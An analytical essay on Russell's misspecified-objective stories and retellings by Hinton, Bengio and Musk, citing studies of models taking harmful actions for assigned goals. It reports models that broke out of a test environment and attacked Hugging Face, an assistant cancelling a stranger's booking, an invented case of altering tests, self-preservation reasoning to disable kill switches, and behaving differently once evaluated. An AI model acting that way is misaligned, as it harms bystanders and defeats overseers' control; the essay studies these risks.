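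The experiment counts against a simple reading of Russell's story, in which a machine treats the typed instruction as its complete objective. If GPT-4 had ranked its options only by their effect on emissions, it would have preferred a nuclear war to a publicity campaign, especially after Ng's hint about humans. But OpenAI had trained it on vast amounts of human writing and then on people's ratings of its answers, so Ng's instruction was only one influence on its behavior. Mitchell had predicted something similar for machines that absorb human culture, although Ng attributes much of the behavior to the training on ratings, which developers added deliberately.

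The evidence for Ng's broader conclusion is much weaker. He doesn't say how many attempts he made. Suppose a model would call the function once in every 100 attempts on average, a rate that would be intolerable in a system that controlled real weapons. Someone who tried 50 times would have about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6), and would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

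Nuclear war may also be an unusually easy case. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on expert-written scenarios. The models nearly always avoided using nuclear weapons but were far more willing to threaten to use them. Ng's result would therefore probably hold for newer models, but it might reflect an aversion to nuclear weapons in particular rather than a general reluctance to harm people. The models' answers in the benchmark also often changed between runs. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that models in simulated war games sometimes, though rarely, chose violent or nuclear action, even in scenarios that began without a conflict.

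Ng also gave GPT-4 a much easier test than the machines in Russell's stories face, because calling the function would plainly end the world. Those machines have to find their own plans, and the danger lies in a chemical reaction or a slow campaign of persuasion that people might not recognise as harmful.

### When a goal and a harm conflict

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing an environmental goal that conflicts with human welfare. The researchers had models debate how to stop the exploitation of the Earth's resources and animals, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The proprietary models included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a human took part to provoke them. Most of the models' comments favoured protecting people and posed a risk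 the researchers classed as manageable. In a separate debate between open models, the two that made the most harmful proposals had been instructed to be provocative. The models had no power to carry out their proposals, so the debates don't show how they would act.

Ng's experiment leaves open what GPT-4 would have done without a harmless alternative. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), Jaipersaud and Creager studied conflicts in which a model must either do something harmful or give up its goal. They classified each response as harmful, a refusal, or neither. GPT-4's publicity campaign would count as neither. In their simulated office tasks, a low rate of harmful actions was mostly due to runs in which the model never resolved the conflict, not to refusals.

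If a model refuses in 8 of 100 hypothetical runs, acts harmfully in 2 and does neither in the other 90, its overall rate of harmful action is 2 per cent. But its rate is 20 per cent in the 10 runs in which it settled the conflict, which may be a better guide to what it would do if it couldn't avoid choosing. Ng's free choice is closer to Russell's story in one way, though, because the climate machine could also have built capture plants.

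Jaipersaud and Creager tested one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 14 goals and 18 harms. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing 100 deaths, and the harms from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. The researchers first had the model compare the goals with one another, and then the harms, to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. The sum of the two scores' effects explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices on a held-back set of conflicts between goals and harms. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was more severe.

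None of the 14 goals was environmental, but the pattern is relevant to Russell's point that a noble goal doesn't make a machine safe. If the pattern holds for environmental goals, a nobler goal could make a model more willing to cause a given harm. But this model gave some weight to the severity of the harm, which a machine with a fixed objective would not do.

The clearest evidence for Russell's distinction between understanding people and serving them comes from tests of how models make business decisions. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave models an operational goal, such as maximising a farm's crop yield, and two options. One achieved the goal but harmed people, for instance by injuring farm workers, while the other was safe but performed worse. In a control set, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture.

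| Model | Chose the option that spared people | Chose the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 87–89% | 42–44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

When the researchers asked the models directly how harmful the options were, the models' judgements agreed with people's. Models that chose the harmful option therefore generally recognised the harm but put the goal first. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal's importance lowered some models' scores for sparing people by more than ten percentage points.

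GPT-4o succeeded the model that Ng could not get to start a nuclear war, but it failed to choose the safe option in more than half of these cases. The scenarios made the harm easier to accept by describing it as small and hard to trace and mentioning that competitors were already doing the same. Newer models did much better at sparing people, but they also gave up their goals when only furniture was at risk. Claude Sonnet 4's near-perfect record may reflect general caution more than careful weighing of people's interests.

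Simhi and colleagues allowed only two answers, so a model couldn't ask its owner what to do, as Russell would want. The test therefore shows which value a model puts first when it has to choose, but not how often a model with more freedom would end up having to make that choice.

In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) tested whether a model would damage living things to meet an operational target, which is the reverse of the climate stories. Each scenario included an option that was good for everyone and one that did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. The researchers applied six levels of pressure. At one level they told the model to treat a single number as its only measure of success, and at others they threatened to decommission it or told it to ignore side effects.

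All the models tested gave environmentally friendly answers to simple dilemmas. Under pressure, however, the open model Qwen3-30B chose the irreversible harm in 64 to 77 per cent of the scenarios that offered it. The weighted average over all six levels was only 25 per cent, so the high rates presumably come from the levels with the most pressure. The scenarios never required sacrificing nature, because the better option was always available.

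Northen and Wang then gave the model a little extra training on documents about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together. This reduced the average to between 0.4 and 8.6 per cent in three versions of the model, although the most intensively trained version did worst. The model's tendency to sacrifice everything for one number was therefore fairly easy to change without increasing its general intelligence. This fits Russell's view that goals and intelligence can vary separately, but it is also encouraging for anyone who hopes to train better goals into a machine.

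A model that obeys the instruction to ignore side effects is doing what its user asked, so the fault lies partly with the user. The level with a single measure of success is closer to Russell's stories, because people often give one target without meaning that nothing else matters.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem by itself. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations of models acting as agents. They found that models could engage in catastrophic behaviour and deception without being told to, and that stronger reasoning often increased the risk.

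### Meeting a measure and defeating its purpose

Current models would easily understand that someone who wants to save the oceans also wants to keep breathing, and Pinker was right to expect this of an intelligent machine. But some models still satisfy the letter of a task and not its spirit, as Bengio and colleagues say of people who exploit legal loopholes.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and taken the answers from another company's database. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes this as "achieving the measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task".

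CSIRO's Liming Zhu also describes a more ordinary case. An Australian asked an AI assistant to book gym classes and then to improve their place on a waiting list. The assistant cancelled a stranger's reservation, which freed a place. As in the carbon dioxide story, the harm was the means of reaching the goal. Zhu points out that such a plan is hard to anticipate, but that its flaw is easy to see once somebody reads the plan. The assistant could probably have recognized the flaw too if someone had asked it.

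Training can produce this behaviour in a model that understands what people want. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer trains a model to write software and gives it 1 point whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. Honest attempts pass 70 per cent of the time, but altering the tests works 95 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so if the model ever tries altering the tests, training will favour that method. The model might still explain correctly, if asked, that its users want software that works, but its score never depended on that knowledge.

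The climate stories still illustrate this failure, as long as "the objective" means the score used to train the machine and not just the sentence somebody typed. But because the stories put the instruction in words, readers can easily think the machine misunderstood it.

These examples may also suggest the wrong kind of plan. If a current model's score depended on a carbon dioxide reading, tampering with the sensor would be far easier than removing people. The reading would return to its preindustrial level while the planet kept warming.

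## Versions by Hinton, Bengio, Musk and others

Russell and other well-known figures have described a machine that saves the planet by getting rid of people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, have told the story as their own, and the businessman Elon Musk has given a warning that sounds much the same.

In Hinton's and Bengio's versions, the machine has a task, such as cutting carbon dioxide, and plans to remove people because they get in the way. In Musk's version, the machine blames people and believes the Earth would be better without them, whether or not anyone has given it a task.

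### Hinton and the goals a machine derives

In an interview that the YouTube channel Newsthink released in August 2026, Hinton imagined a user asking a chatbot to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to Red Sky Alliance's *That's Very Scary*, a copy of a Business Insider report, he said that the chatbot, being fairly smart, would work out that "the best way to do that is just to get rid of people". Hinton may have told the story earlier.

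His point is about subgoals, the intermediate goals that a machine adopts in order to reach the one it was given. Removing people is the subgoal in the carbon dioxide story. People give machines goals, he said, "and from those goals they derive other goals", which nobody can necessarily predict. On the podcast One Decision, he gave the harmless example of someone who wants a holiday abroad and has to get to an airport first.

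Hinton said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart AI systems would very quickly try to stay alive and get more control (Fortune, 2025). Omohundro and Bostrom had described both as instrumental goals. These subgoals help with almost any task, while removing people helps only with tasks that people make harder.

If the user asks the chatbot to reduce carbon dioxide and keep everyone alive, it no longer has a reason to remove people. It still has a reason to stay in control, because it can't reduce carbon dioxide if it is switched off. The carbon dioxide story therefore illustrates the part of Hinton's worry that a more careful user could address.

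Good evidence supports Hinton's general claim about subgoals. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Red Sky Alliance recounts that the models inferred the company might hold information useful for the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions. Each step was a subgoal of getting a good score, just as getting to the airport is a subgoal of going on holiday. The incident shows that machines will derive harmful subgoals, but not how far they would go, since the models stole information and injured nobody.

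### A machine smart enough to know better

Hinton told the story again in an interview with the Atlantic on 24 September, with an added concession. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that in this version a moderately intelligent machine asked for less carbon dioxide decides to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that whoever made the request wanted "a better world to live in" and probably didn't intend that.

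This is close to what Pinker and Mitchell argue, and it makes the story harder to believe. The plan now requires a machine of intermediate intelligence, which knows that people emit carbon dioxide but doesn't understand why that concerns them. Yet the machine would have to be extremely capable to overcome eight billion people who wanted to live, and a machine that capable would probably also understand the request.

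A machine could still be very good at designing weapons and poor at understanding requests. But chatbots have developed in roughly the opposite order. They could explain the purpose of a carbon target long before anyone would have trusted them to run a power station.

Hinton attributes the danger to the machine's priorities as well as to misunderstanding. He said that more intelligence might make people safer if the machine's "main concern is our well-being", but that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Russell similarly replied to Brooks that a machine can understand a harm perfectly well and still give it no weight.

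The phrase "whatever goal you give them" is ambiguous, however. If it means what the user intended, a really smart machine would leave people alone, as Hinton concedes. His warning makes sense if the goal is instead whatever the developers rewarded during training, because the machine might then understand the user's intention and ignore it.

He also describes a danger that doesn't depend on either meaning. He said that even a "very benevolent" superintelligence would push people aside when its task required it, and that much of the time it would take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". Suppose a government asks such a machine to cut emissions without hurting anyone. Parliament has spent six years arguing about a carbon tax, so the machine takes over the energy ministry and the tax office and imposes one. Emissions fall and everyone lives, but nobody can vote the policy out.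 The instructions were clear enough about harm, so the danger comes from the machine's power. In Russell's terms, the omitted variable is people's ability to govern themselves.

Hinton proposes giving AI systems what he calls "maternal instincts", so that they care more about people than about themselves. He likes the comparison because a baby can influence its mother even though she is far more intelligent. Such instincts would presumably prevent extinction, but they might not stop an AI from taking over the energy ministry, since loving parents still make decisions for their children. Russell's machine, which is uncertain about what people want, would at least have a reason to ask before acting.

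A week later, the South Korean columnist 이 (2026), in *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"* ("AI answered: 'Get rid of humans'"), credited Hinton with the carbon dioxide example and kept his point that the machine needs no malice, but left out his concession about a really smart machine. The column also suggested checking whether developers have installed a kill switch. However, a machine that had acquired Hinton's first subgoal, staying alive, would have a reason to disable it.

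### What Hinton told senators

Eight days before the Atlantic interview, Hinton was in Washington. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) announced a bipartisan session on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Afterwards, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

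He told the Atlantic that the argument that resonated with the lawmakers compared AI regulation with the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines are safe enough to sell in the United States. Ma reports that Hinton wants the government to have independent evaluators who test models. He thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

This comparison is more useful to a legislator than the carbon dioxide story because it suggests something to do. A drug trial can show that a medicine damages the liver before anyone knows how. Evaluators could likewise find that a model does harm before knowing whether unclear instructions or dangerous subgoals caused it.

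The comparison with FDA drug approval fails in one important respect, because a machine, unlike a medicine, could behave well during the trial and differently after approval. A climate machine that builds capture plants while it is weak, and turns on people only once it is likely to win, would pass every test that evaluators gave it in the meantime. Evaluators would also need a way to examine what the machine would do with more power.

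### Bengio and the meaning of harm

Bengio, of the University of Montreal, gave his version three years before these interviews with Hinton. In a Global News article published on 19 June 2023 (Mannie 2023), he imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change. The AI "may design a virus that decimates the human population", he said, because "our instructions were not clear enough on what harm meant". He added that humans are "the main obstacle to fixing the climate crisis".

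He presumably used "decimates" to mean that the virus kills most people, since the plan wouldn't make sense otherwise. Killing one in ten, the word's old sense, would have reduced the population from 8 billion to 7.2 billion, about what it had been a decade earlier, when emissions were nearly as high.

Bengio's point is about unclear instructions. His wording addresses a weakness in Russell's carbon dioxide example, in which the designers forget to mention that people should survive. Bengio's designers apparently did say something about harm, but they used a word they hadn't defined well enough.

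A machine told to fix the climate while causing as little harm as possible could find a deadly virus acceptable if harm were defined badly enough. Suppose it measures harm by the number of people who die from either climate change or its own plan over the next 300 years. It predicts that climate change would kill 3 billion people in that time, and that a virus killing 2 billion now would prevent almost all of those deaths. By that measure, releasing the virus does less harm than leaving people alone. These figures are invented, but moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether to count all deaths or only the deaths one causes.

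If the designers make the machine count only deaths it causes itself, the virus becomes the worst plan available. However, the machine can now let any number of people die in a heatwave without penalty. A virus that made people infertile would also be acceptable, because it wouldn't kill anyone. Even with a single prohibition on "harm", somebody has to decide what counts as harm, so the designers face the same difficulty as someone making a list of prohibitions.

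Bengio's remedy differs from Russell's and Hinton's. He wants AI systems that resemble idealised scientists. These systems would answer questions and build theories, but they would have no goals and couldn't act in the world on their own. Engineers and human scientists would use the answers, so there would always be a person who "makes the moral decision". He and his colleagues later developed the idea in the paper where they warned about goal misgeneralisation.

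This remedy suits the virus example because it takes away the machine's power to carry out a plan, so nobody has to write a perfect definition of harm. If somebody asked such a system for the fastest way to cut emissions and it described a virus, the people reading the answer would be horrified and ask for something else. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post by Bengio from the previous month, likewise attributes the danger to systems that can act autonomously, without people checking whether their actions are acceptable.

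The people in the loop have to understand what they read, just as they must when Russell's machine asks permission. They also have to be decent, because an engineer who wanted to kill most of humanity could ask for the virus and build it. Mannie points out that one country, company or person could also ignore the rules and build an AI with goals anyway.

By 2026, Bengio was still describing alignment in terms of instructions. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying the problem is how to make sure AIs "will behave according to our instructions". This is slightly misleading as a short definition, because people die in his own example when the machine arguably does behave according to its instructions.

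### Whether these versions come from Russell

Russell published his carbon dioxide example in 2019, four years before Bengio's virus example and seven before Hinton's 2026 interviews, so both men could easily have read it. Mannie's article also compares people with gorillas and calls this "the gorilla problem", as Russell does in *Human Compatible*. In the article, the comparison comes from the philosopher Karina Vold, not Bengio, and Russell isn't mentioned.

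The story is also easy to invent. Everyone knows that people emit carbon dioxide, so anyone looking for an example of a good goal with a terrible solution could quickly think of this one. It has no unusual detail that would identify its source, whereas the ocean story includes a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, which two people are unlikely to think of independently.

Hinton's and Bengio's versions also differ too much from Russell's to be simple copies. Bengio's includes a virus and a badly defined prohibition, and Hinton's has two machines of different intelligence that reach different conclusions.

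### Musk and the extinctionists

Musk described a different danger on Joe Rogan's podcast on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety. He said some environmentalists were "extinctionists" who, as The Independent's article *Elon Musk* reported, "view humanity as a plague on the surface of the earth". His example was Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who thinks the best thing people can do for the planet is to stop having children. Musk claimed that some people at technology companies think similarly.

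Musk said that if extinctionists program an AI, its utility function "will be the extinction of humanity". A utility function scores each possible outcome, so it serves as an objective. Oman Observer's *Musk warns of AI posing existential risk if it were 'anti-human'* also quotes him saying that such programmers "won't even think it's bad".

That last remark separates Musk's argument from Russell's. Russell's designers would be appalled by what their machine had done, as Midas was, whereas Musk's programmers would be pleased because they would see no mistake in its objective. The rest of humanity's disagreement would therefore be with the programmers themselves.

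News reports give three versions of how this might happen. In the version from The Star (2023), a Kenyan newspaper, people would use AI as a weapon to end human life and so protect the planet. In the second, the utility function version, programmers deliberately give the machine their own goal. Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* quotes a third, in which nobody has to intend anything. Musk said that if developers "implicitly" programmed an AI with the values he blames for the decline of downtown San Francisco, they could also implicitly program it to believe it should try to cause human extinction. Referring to Knight, he said the AI "could conclude, like he did".

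The step from San Francisco to extinction is weak as it stands. Even if Musk is right about the city, nobody who governs it wants humanity to disappear, and many bad policies come from people who care deeply about others. The more general point that developers may pass on values they never wrote down and don't realise they have doesn't depend on this example.

Musk is also unfair to Knight in one respect, because Knight's movement has "voluntary" in its name and asks people to choose not to have children. A machine that adopted all of Knight's values would leave that choice to each couple. A machine that killed people for the planet's sake would share his conclusion that the planet would be better off without them, but not his commitment to consent.

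Musk's machine has a view on whether people should exist, but Russell's energy-saving machine would bring about what Knight hopes for without one.

### Why a fuller description of the task would not help

An example with invented numbers shows where the two arguments differ. Suppose a machine rates nature and people's welfare from 0 to 100 in each possible future, multiplies the welfare score by a weight, and adds the two. In one future, people switch to clean energy and live well, so nature scores 70 and welfare scores 90. In the other, there are no people, and nature scores 95.

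| Weight on people's welfare | Clean energy, with people | No people | What the machine prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 95 | People |
| 0.5 | 115 | 95 | People |
| 0.2 | 88 | 95 | No people |
| 0 | 70 | 95 | No people |
| −0.5 | 25 | 95 | No people |

The machine prefers an empty planet whenever the weight is below about 0.28.

With a weight of 0.2, the machine takes into account how well people live, but it values nature more. Even a complete description of the task, including the target, the deadline and the type of capture plant, would tell the machine what its owners wanted without changing how much it valued them. A prohibition on killing would help only if the machine gave obedience more weight than the improvement in nature.

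A weight of zero produces the same behaviour whether the designers forgot about people or thought that people didn't matter, but the remedy differs. Designers who forgot will change the number once somebody points it out, while those who meant it will refuse, and other people will have to stop them.

Clean technology can still save people from some machines that rank nature above them. If people also returned most of their farmland to forest, nature might score 90 with people present. The machine with a weight of 0.2 would then score that future at 108 and leave people alone. People were still partly an obstacle to this machine's goal, though that goal was much broader than a carbon target. A machine whose utility function was extinction itself, as Musk described, would keep its plan however little damage people did.

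Russell's remedy also works differently here, because the result depends on whom the machine asks. If an uncertain machine asked only extinctionists whether to proceed, they would say yes. Russell wants machines to serve everyone's preferences, and almost everyone wants humanity to continue, so a machine built to his design would overrule the extinctionists, but they would have no reason to build it that way.

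Musk's argument is therefore about who controls the technology and which ideas they hold. His response fits this argument. NBC DFW's *Elon Musk told Joe Rogan he bought Twitter* reports him saying that he did so to stop an extinctionist cult from spreading a "mind virus". Changing what people read might conceivably affect which values developers build into AI, but it would not prevent the mistake of a well-meaning chemist who forgot to mention oxygen.

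Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned around the same time against letting "speculative" predictions distract people from more immediate problems. That criticism applies to Hinton's and Bengio's stories as much as to Musk's. A more specific objection to Musk's is that very few people want humanity to die out, and those few would need control of one of the world's most expensive technologies.

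### Machines that call people a disease

The idea of a machine that condemns people was familiar from films long before Musk. In *The Matrix* (1999), a program called Agent Smith tells a prisoner that people multiply until they have used up every natural resource and then move on, like a virus. Smith's opinion doesn't explain what the machines in the film do. They keep billions of people alive in pods as a source of energy, although his speech sounds like a reason for exterminating humanity.

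In the film *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer, VIKI, complains about war and pollution while its robots confine people by force. Its rules tell it to protect people, and it concludes that they are too dangerous to themselves to remain free. It cites the poisoned Earth as evidence that they can't look after themselves. VIKI is closer to Hinton's benevolent machine that takes control to get things done than to Musk's extinctionist AI, although a viewer who remembered only the speech would probably group it with Musk's.

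A machine's speech against humanity is therefore poor evidence of why it acts. The test is whether it would behave differently if it thought better of people. VIKI would give people back their freedom if they became peaceful and careful, while Smith's masters would keep everyone in the pods even then.

### How a machine might come to hold such a view

In the Newsthink interview, Hinton described how a machine could acquire a value that nobody gave it, which he called "even more worrying" than the carbon dioxide story. In his account, developers train a chatbot to give wrong answers on purpose. The chatbot knows the answers are wrong, so it learns that lying is acceptable. It could then lie about subjects that never came up in training.

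The example isn't environmental, but it supplies the step missing from Musk's remark about San Francisco. If a chatbot can generalise from wrong answers to dishonesty, it might also generalise from many small judgements that put nature before people to giving people little weight in general. Whether it would depends on the training, and raters who reward an answer about saving a wetland usually also reward answers that keep people safe.

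Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, worries about what AIs learn from watching people. In an NZ Herald interview about his book *Scary Smart*, he compared AIs to very fast children and said that they are observing us and that "I'm sorry to say, we suck". Children often copy bad behaviour without condemning anyone. An AI that learned from how people treat other animals might conclude that people are wicked, or that the strong may do as they like with the weak. Either conclusion could be dangerous, but the AI would be blaming people only in the first case.

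This possibility is awkward for Mitchell, who expects machines to acquire human values from human culture. That culture includes Knight's writings and speeches like Agent Smith's, but they are a tiny part of it. In most of what they write, people take for granted that humans should go on living.

The language models in Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' debates mostly favoured protecting people, which is mildly reassuring. Northen and Wang's retraining experiment gives a reason for caution. If a small set of documents can make a model much less willing to damage nature, someone who shared the extinctionists' views could try to use other documents to make it less willing to protect people.

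## What reports and explainers kept of Russell's examples

Wells retold Russell's carbon dioxide story for the news site Inverse within days of his telling it on BBC radio in October 2019. She explains that the danger is machines that follow people's commands too well, not machines that disobey. Her subtitle says they are "not trying to kill us" but might do so accidentally. She also includes the second half of the story, in which people rule out killing and the machine persuades them to have fewer children.

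"Accidentally" fits the ocean example better than the climate one. In the climate example, the machine gets rid of people on purpose, and the accident happened earlier, when people chose its objective.

Wells then turns from the machine's objective to the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and the others require it to obey orders and protect itself. Asimov's stories showed the laws failing, and Wells concludes that people and robots must agree on what counts as harm and whether one harm can outweigh another. She calls this a "catch-22" and thinks Russell's example illustrates it, because climate change harms people and so does eliminating them.

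Russell's machine doesn't face this dilemma because its objective counts only carbon dioxide, so it never compares the two harms. A machine that did compare them would have an easy choice, since even severe climate change would leave many people alive.

Asimov's First Law is more useful as an example of patching, although Wells doesn't use it that way. It would stop the machine from killing anyone, but persuading a couple to have one child instead of two doesn't obviously injure them. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary in the June 2022 *Socialist Standard*, the EU asked Russell whether it could make Asimov's laws into real law, and he called them illogical and unworkable.

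Wells ends with *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 290-page report on cultural values and ethical goals for designers, produced by an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. The initiative's director had described the report to Inverse in March 2019, seven months before Russell's broadcast, so Wells was probably using material the site already had. Such a report could help where cultures disagree, but almost everyone agrees that humanity should survive an attempt to fix the climate. Wells never mentions uncertainty about the objective. Her readers could easily conclude that people need to settle their values and write them down, which is close to the approach Russell rejects.

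### Which examples writers chose

Few other writers who describe Russell's work use either environmental story. Danny Fortson used the ocean story in an interview for The Times of London, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He quotes it and the cancer story almost in full, including the word "Oops" at the end of both, which makes it clear that the deaths are a mistake and not an attack.

Colin Marshall retold the ocean story for Open Culture when he introduced the TED-Ed film. He keeps the details that the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen and that people take several hours to die. He adds that a machine could "quite plausibly" choose this reaction, which is a stronger claim than Russell makes or the chemistry supports.

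Other writers preferred Bostrom's paperclip story, in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people. Scott Alexander used it in his January 2020 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex to explain the problem that *Human Compatible* tries to solve. Alexander thinks the book manages to make superintelligence sound normal because Russell mentions the strange scenarios without dwelling on them. That is a good reason to leave out the ocean story, and because the story is only one paragraph long, omitting it doesn't misrepresent the book.

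Some of the substitutes are better than the originals. Prospect's report on the Reith Lectures includes an example from Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist in Berlin. Someone asks a machine to sell more IVF, and it encourages people to put off having children so that more will need IVF later. Like Russell's energy-saving machine, it reaches its goal by changing when or whether people have children. But the example doesn't require superintelligence, and a company might give a machine this goal.

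*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article, cites *Human Compatible* on the alignment problem but takes an example from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. In it, a machine has to minimise human suffering, and since people always find some way to suffer, its best plan is to end the human race. This is the carbon dioxide story with a stronger link between the target and extinction, because a carbon dioxide target can be met with some people still alive, while human suffering ends completely only if no one is left.

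The environmental stories would have suited the article, in which Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, obliges governments to regulate AI before scientists agree on how dangerous it is.

*The most profound change in human history*, a school news article from The Day, replaces the environmental goal with a selfish one. In its example, a machine that has to make money on the stock market invests in arms companies and then starts a world war. The plan is easy to follow, but a pupil might reply that people should just give machines better goals. Russell told the ocean and cancer stories in the book to answer that objection.

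In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for Physics Today, Dihal (2020) discusses real climate change rather than Russell's examples. Dihal, who leads a Cambridge project on the stories people tell about AI, argues that catastrophic global warming or a world war is a greater risk to today's children than superintelligence. She also points out that AI already affects the climate, since it improves climate projections and its servers use a great deal of electricity.

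### Ten accounts compared

The table shows which of the five features of Russell's argument appear in each of ten accounts. "Goal" means that people supply the goal, "no malice" means that the machine bears no ill will, and "omission" means that the harm comes from what the goal leaves out. "Patching" means that the writer explains why people can't correct the goal as they go along, and "remedy" means uncertainty about the objective, in any recognisable form.

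| Account | Date | Example | Features kept | What the writer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | October 2019 | Carbon dioxide | Goal, no malice, patching; omission in part | Asimov's laws, the IEEE report |
| BBC | October 2019 | None | Goal, no malice, omission | Nothing |
| NZ Herald (Fortson) | About late 2019 | Ocean, cancer | All five | Jobs, a guide to AI |
| Slate Star Codex | January 2020 | Paperclips | Goal, omission, patching, remedy | Doubts about the remedy |
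| Dihal | February 2020 | None | None clearly | Real climate change |
| Prospect | December 2021 | Paperclips, IVF | Goal, omission, remedy | Pinker's objection |
| The Day | Undated, about 2021 | Stock market | Goal, omission | Teaching AI morality |
| *Socialist Standard* | June 2022 | None | Goal, no malice, omission, remedy | Nothing |
| Open Culture | December 2022 | Ocean | Goal, omission, remedy | Drones, other uses of AI |
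| Druzin and colleagues | March 2025 | Paperclips, suffering | Goal, no malice, omission, patching | A legal duty to regulate |

The BBC entry, *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert*, is a two-sentence introduction to Russell's radio interview. The entry for Druzin and colleagues covers their explanation of the risk, not their legal argument.

The accounts came from following up reports on Russell's book and lectures, and from web searches for details such as the catalyst, the quarter of the oxygen, preindustrial carbon dioxide and a population of zero. Most searches were in English, with a few in French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. The searches didn't cover recent news properly, and they turned up no account from 2025 or 2026 that credits Russell with either story.

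A sample like this can't show how common any change is. Searching for Russell's exact details over-represents writers who copied him closely. The reports on his book and lectures have the opposite bias, because many of their writers weren't trying to retell the stories.

### What happened to the remedy

Five of the ten accounts include Russell's remedy. Length doesn't explain why the others omit it. The *Socialist Standard*'s writer summarises four lectures in about a page, without telling any story, and still reports that a machine must ask what people want and let them switch it off. Wells leaves out the remedy but includes all three of Asimov's laws.

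The writers' sources probably matter more. In his 2022 interview for the World Economic Forum, Russell told the ocean story and explained his remedy in a single answer. Marshall worked from the film of that interview and kept both. The radio remarks that Wells quotes contain no remedy. The Day's writer describes a lecture at the British Library, where Russell gave the first of his four Reith Lectures. Russell didn't set out his design principles until the fourth, so the article may have come too early to include them.

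Russell's own short versions of these stories leave out his solution. In the book, the ocean and cancer stories both end with "Oops", and he explains his solution in later chapters. In the New York Times, he tells the carbon dioxide story as a one-sentence question and answers it only after a paragraph about off-switches. Quoting only that sentence, as Mitchell did, presents the danger without the solution. The sentence is still a faithful example of a misspecified objective, because it includes both a goal and a disastrous way of meeting it.

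Writers who include Russell's remedy often change what it means. Fortson quotes Russell as saying that people should "simply define the goal as 'Be helpful to humans'". That sounds like another fixed objective, only vaguer. A machine could decide that a healthy sea is the most helpful thing and pursue it with complete certainty. Fortson avoids this reading by adding that the machine would have to keep asking questions and watching how people behave.

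Marshall describes the remedy as programming in "a certain lack of confidence", but a machine can lack confidence about different things. If it is unsure whether its catalyst will work, it has a reason to run more experiments, but it has a reason to ask people about the oxygen only if it is also unsure what they want.

In the *Socialist Standard*'s summary, the machine "must always allow itself to be switched off". This turns a consequence of Russell's design into a rule much like Asimov's. A machine that obeys such a rule may still have a reason to look for a loophole, whereas Russell's machine lets people switch it off because it expects them to know something it doesn't.

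The Day's article offers a different solution, teaching AI to think morally. It attributes this view to "some" people, not to Russell, and contrasts it with the view that no AI will ever outsmart humanity. The school format probably encouraged this contrast, since the article ends with a question for pupils to debate. But a machine with strong moral principles could be just as certain of them as the ocean machine is of its target.

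Dihal came close to describing Russell's remedy but mislabelled it. She quotes his statement that machines are beneficial to the extent that they can be expected to achieve "our objectives", calls it his "definition of intelligence", and finds it confusing. It is actually his definition of a *beneficial* machine. In the New York Times, he contrasts it with the standard model, in which machines are intelligent to the extent that they achieve "their objectives". Under Russell's definition, the objectives are in people's heads, so the machine can't be sure what they are.

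Alexander gives the best explanation of the remedy. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips starts turning its owner's dog into them, and the owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. If the machine treats orders as evidence of what its owner wants, it will treat the lunge as evidence too. It can infer that continuing would make things worse, even if it can't identify exactly what it did wrong, so it stops.

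He also describes a problem with the machine's initial beliefs. In an example from the book, a robot has good evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that the day might matter, it will never learn the truth, however much evidence it gets. But if it considers every possibility, it may learn only what she thinks at 12:08 on one night in January.

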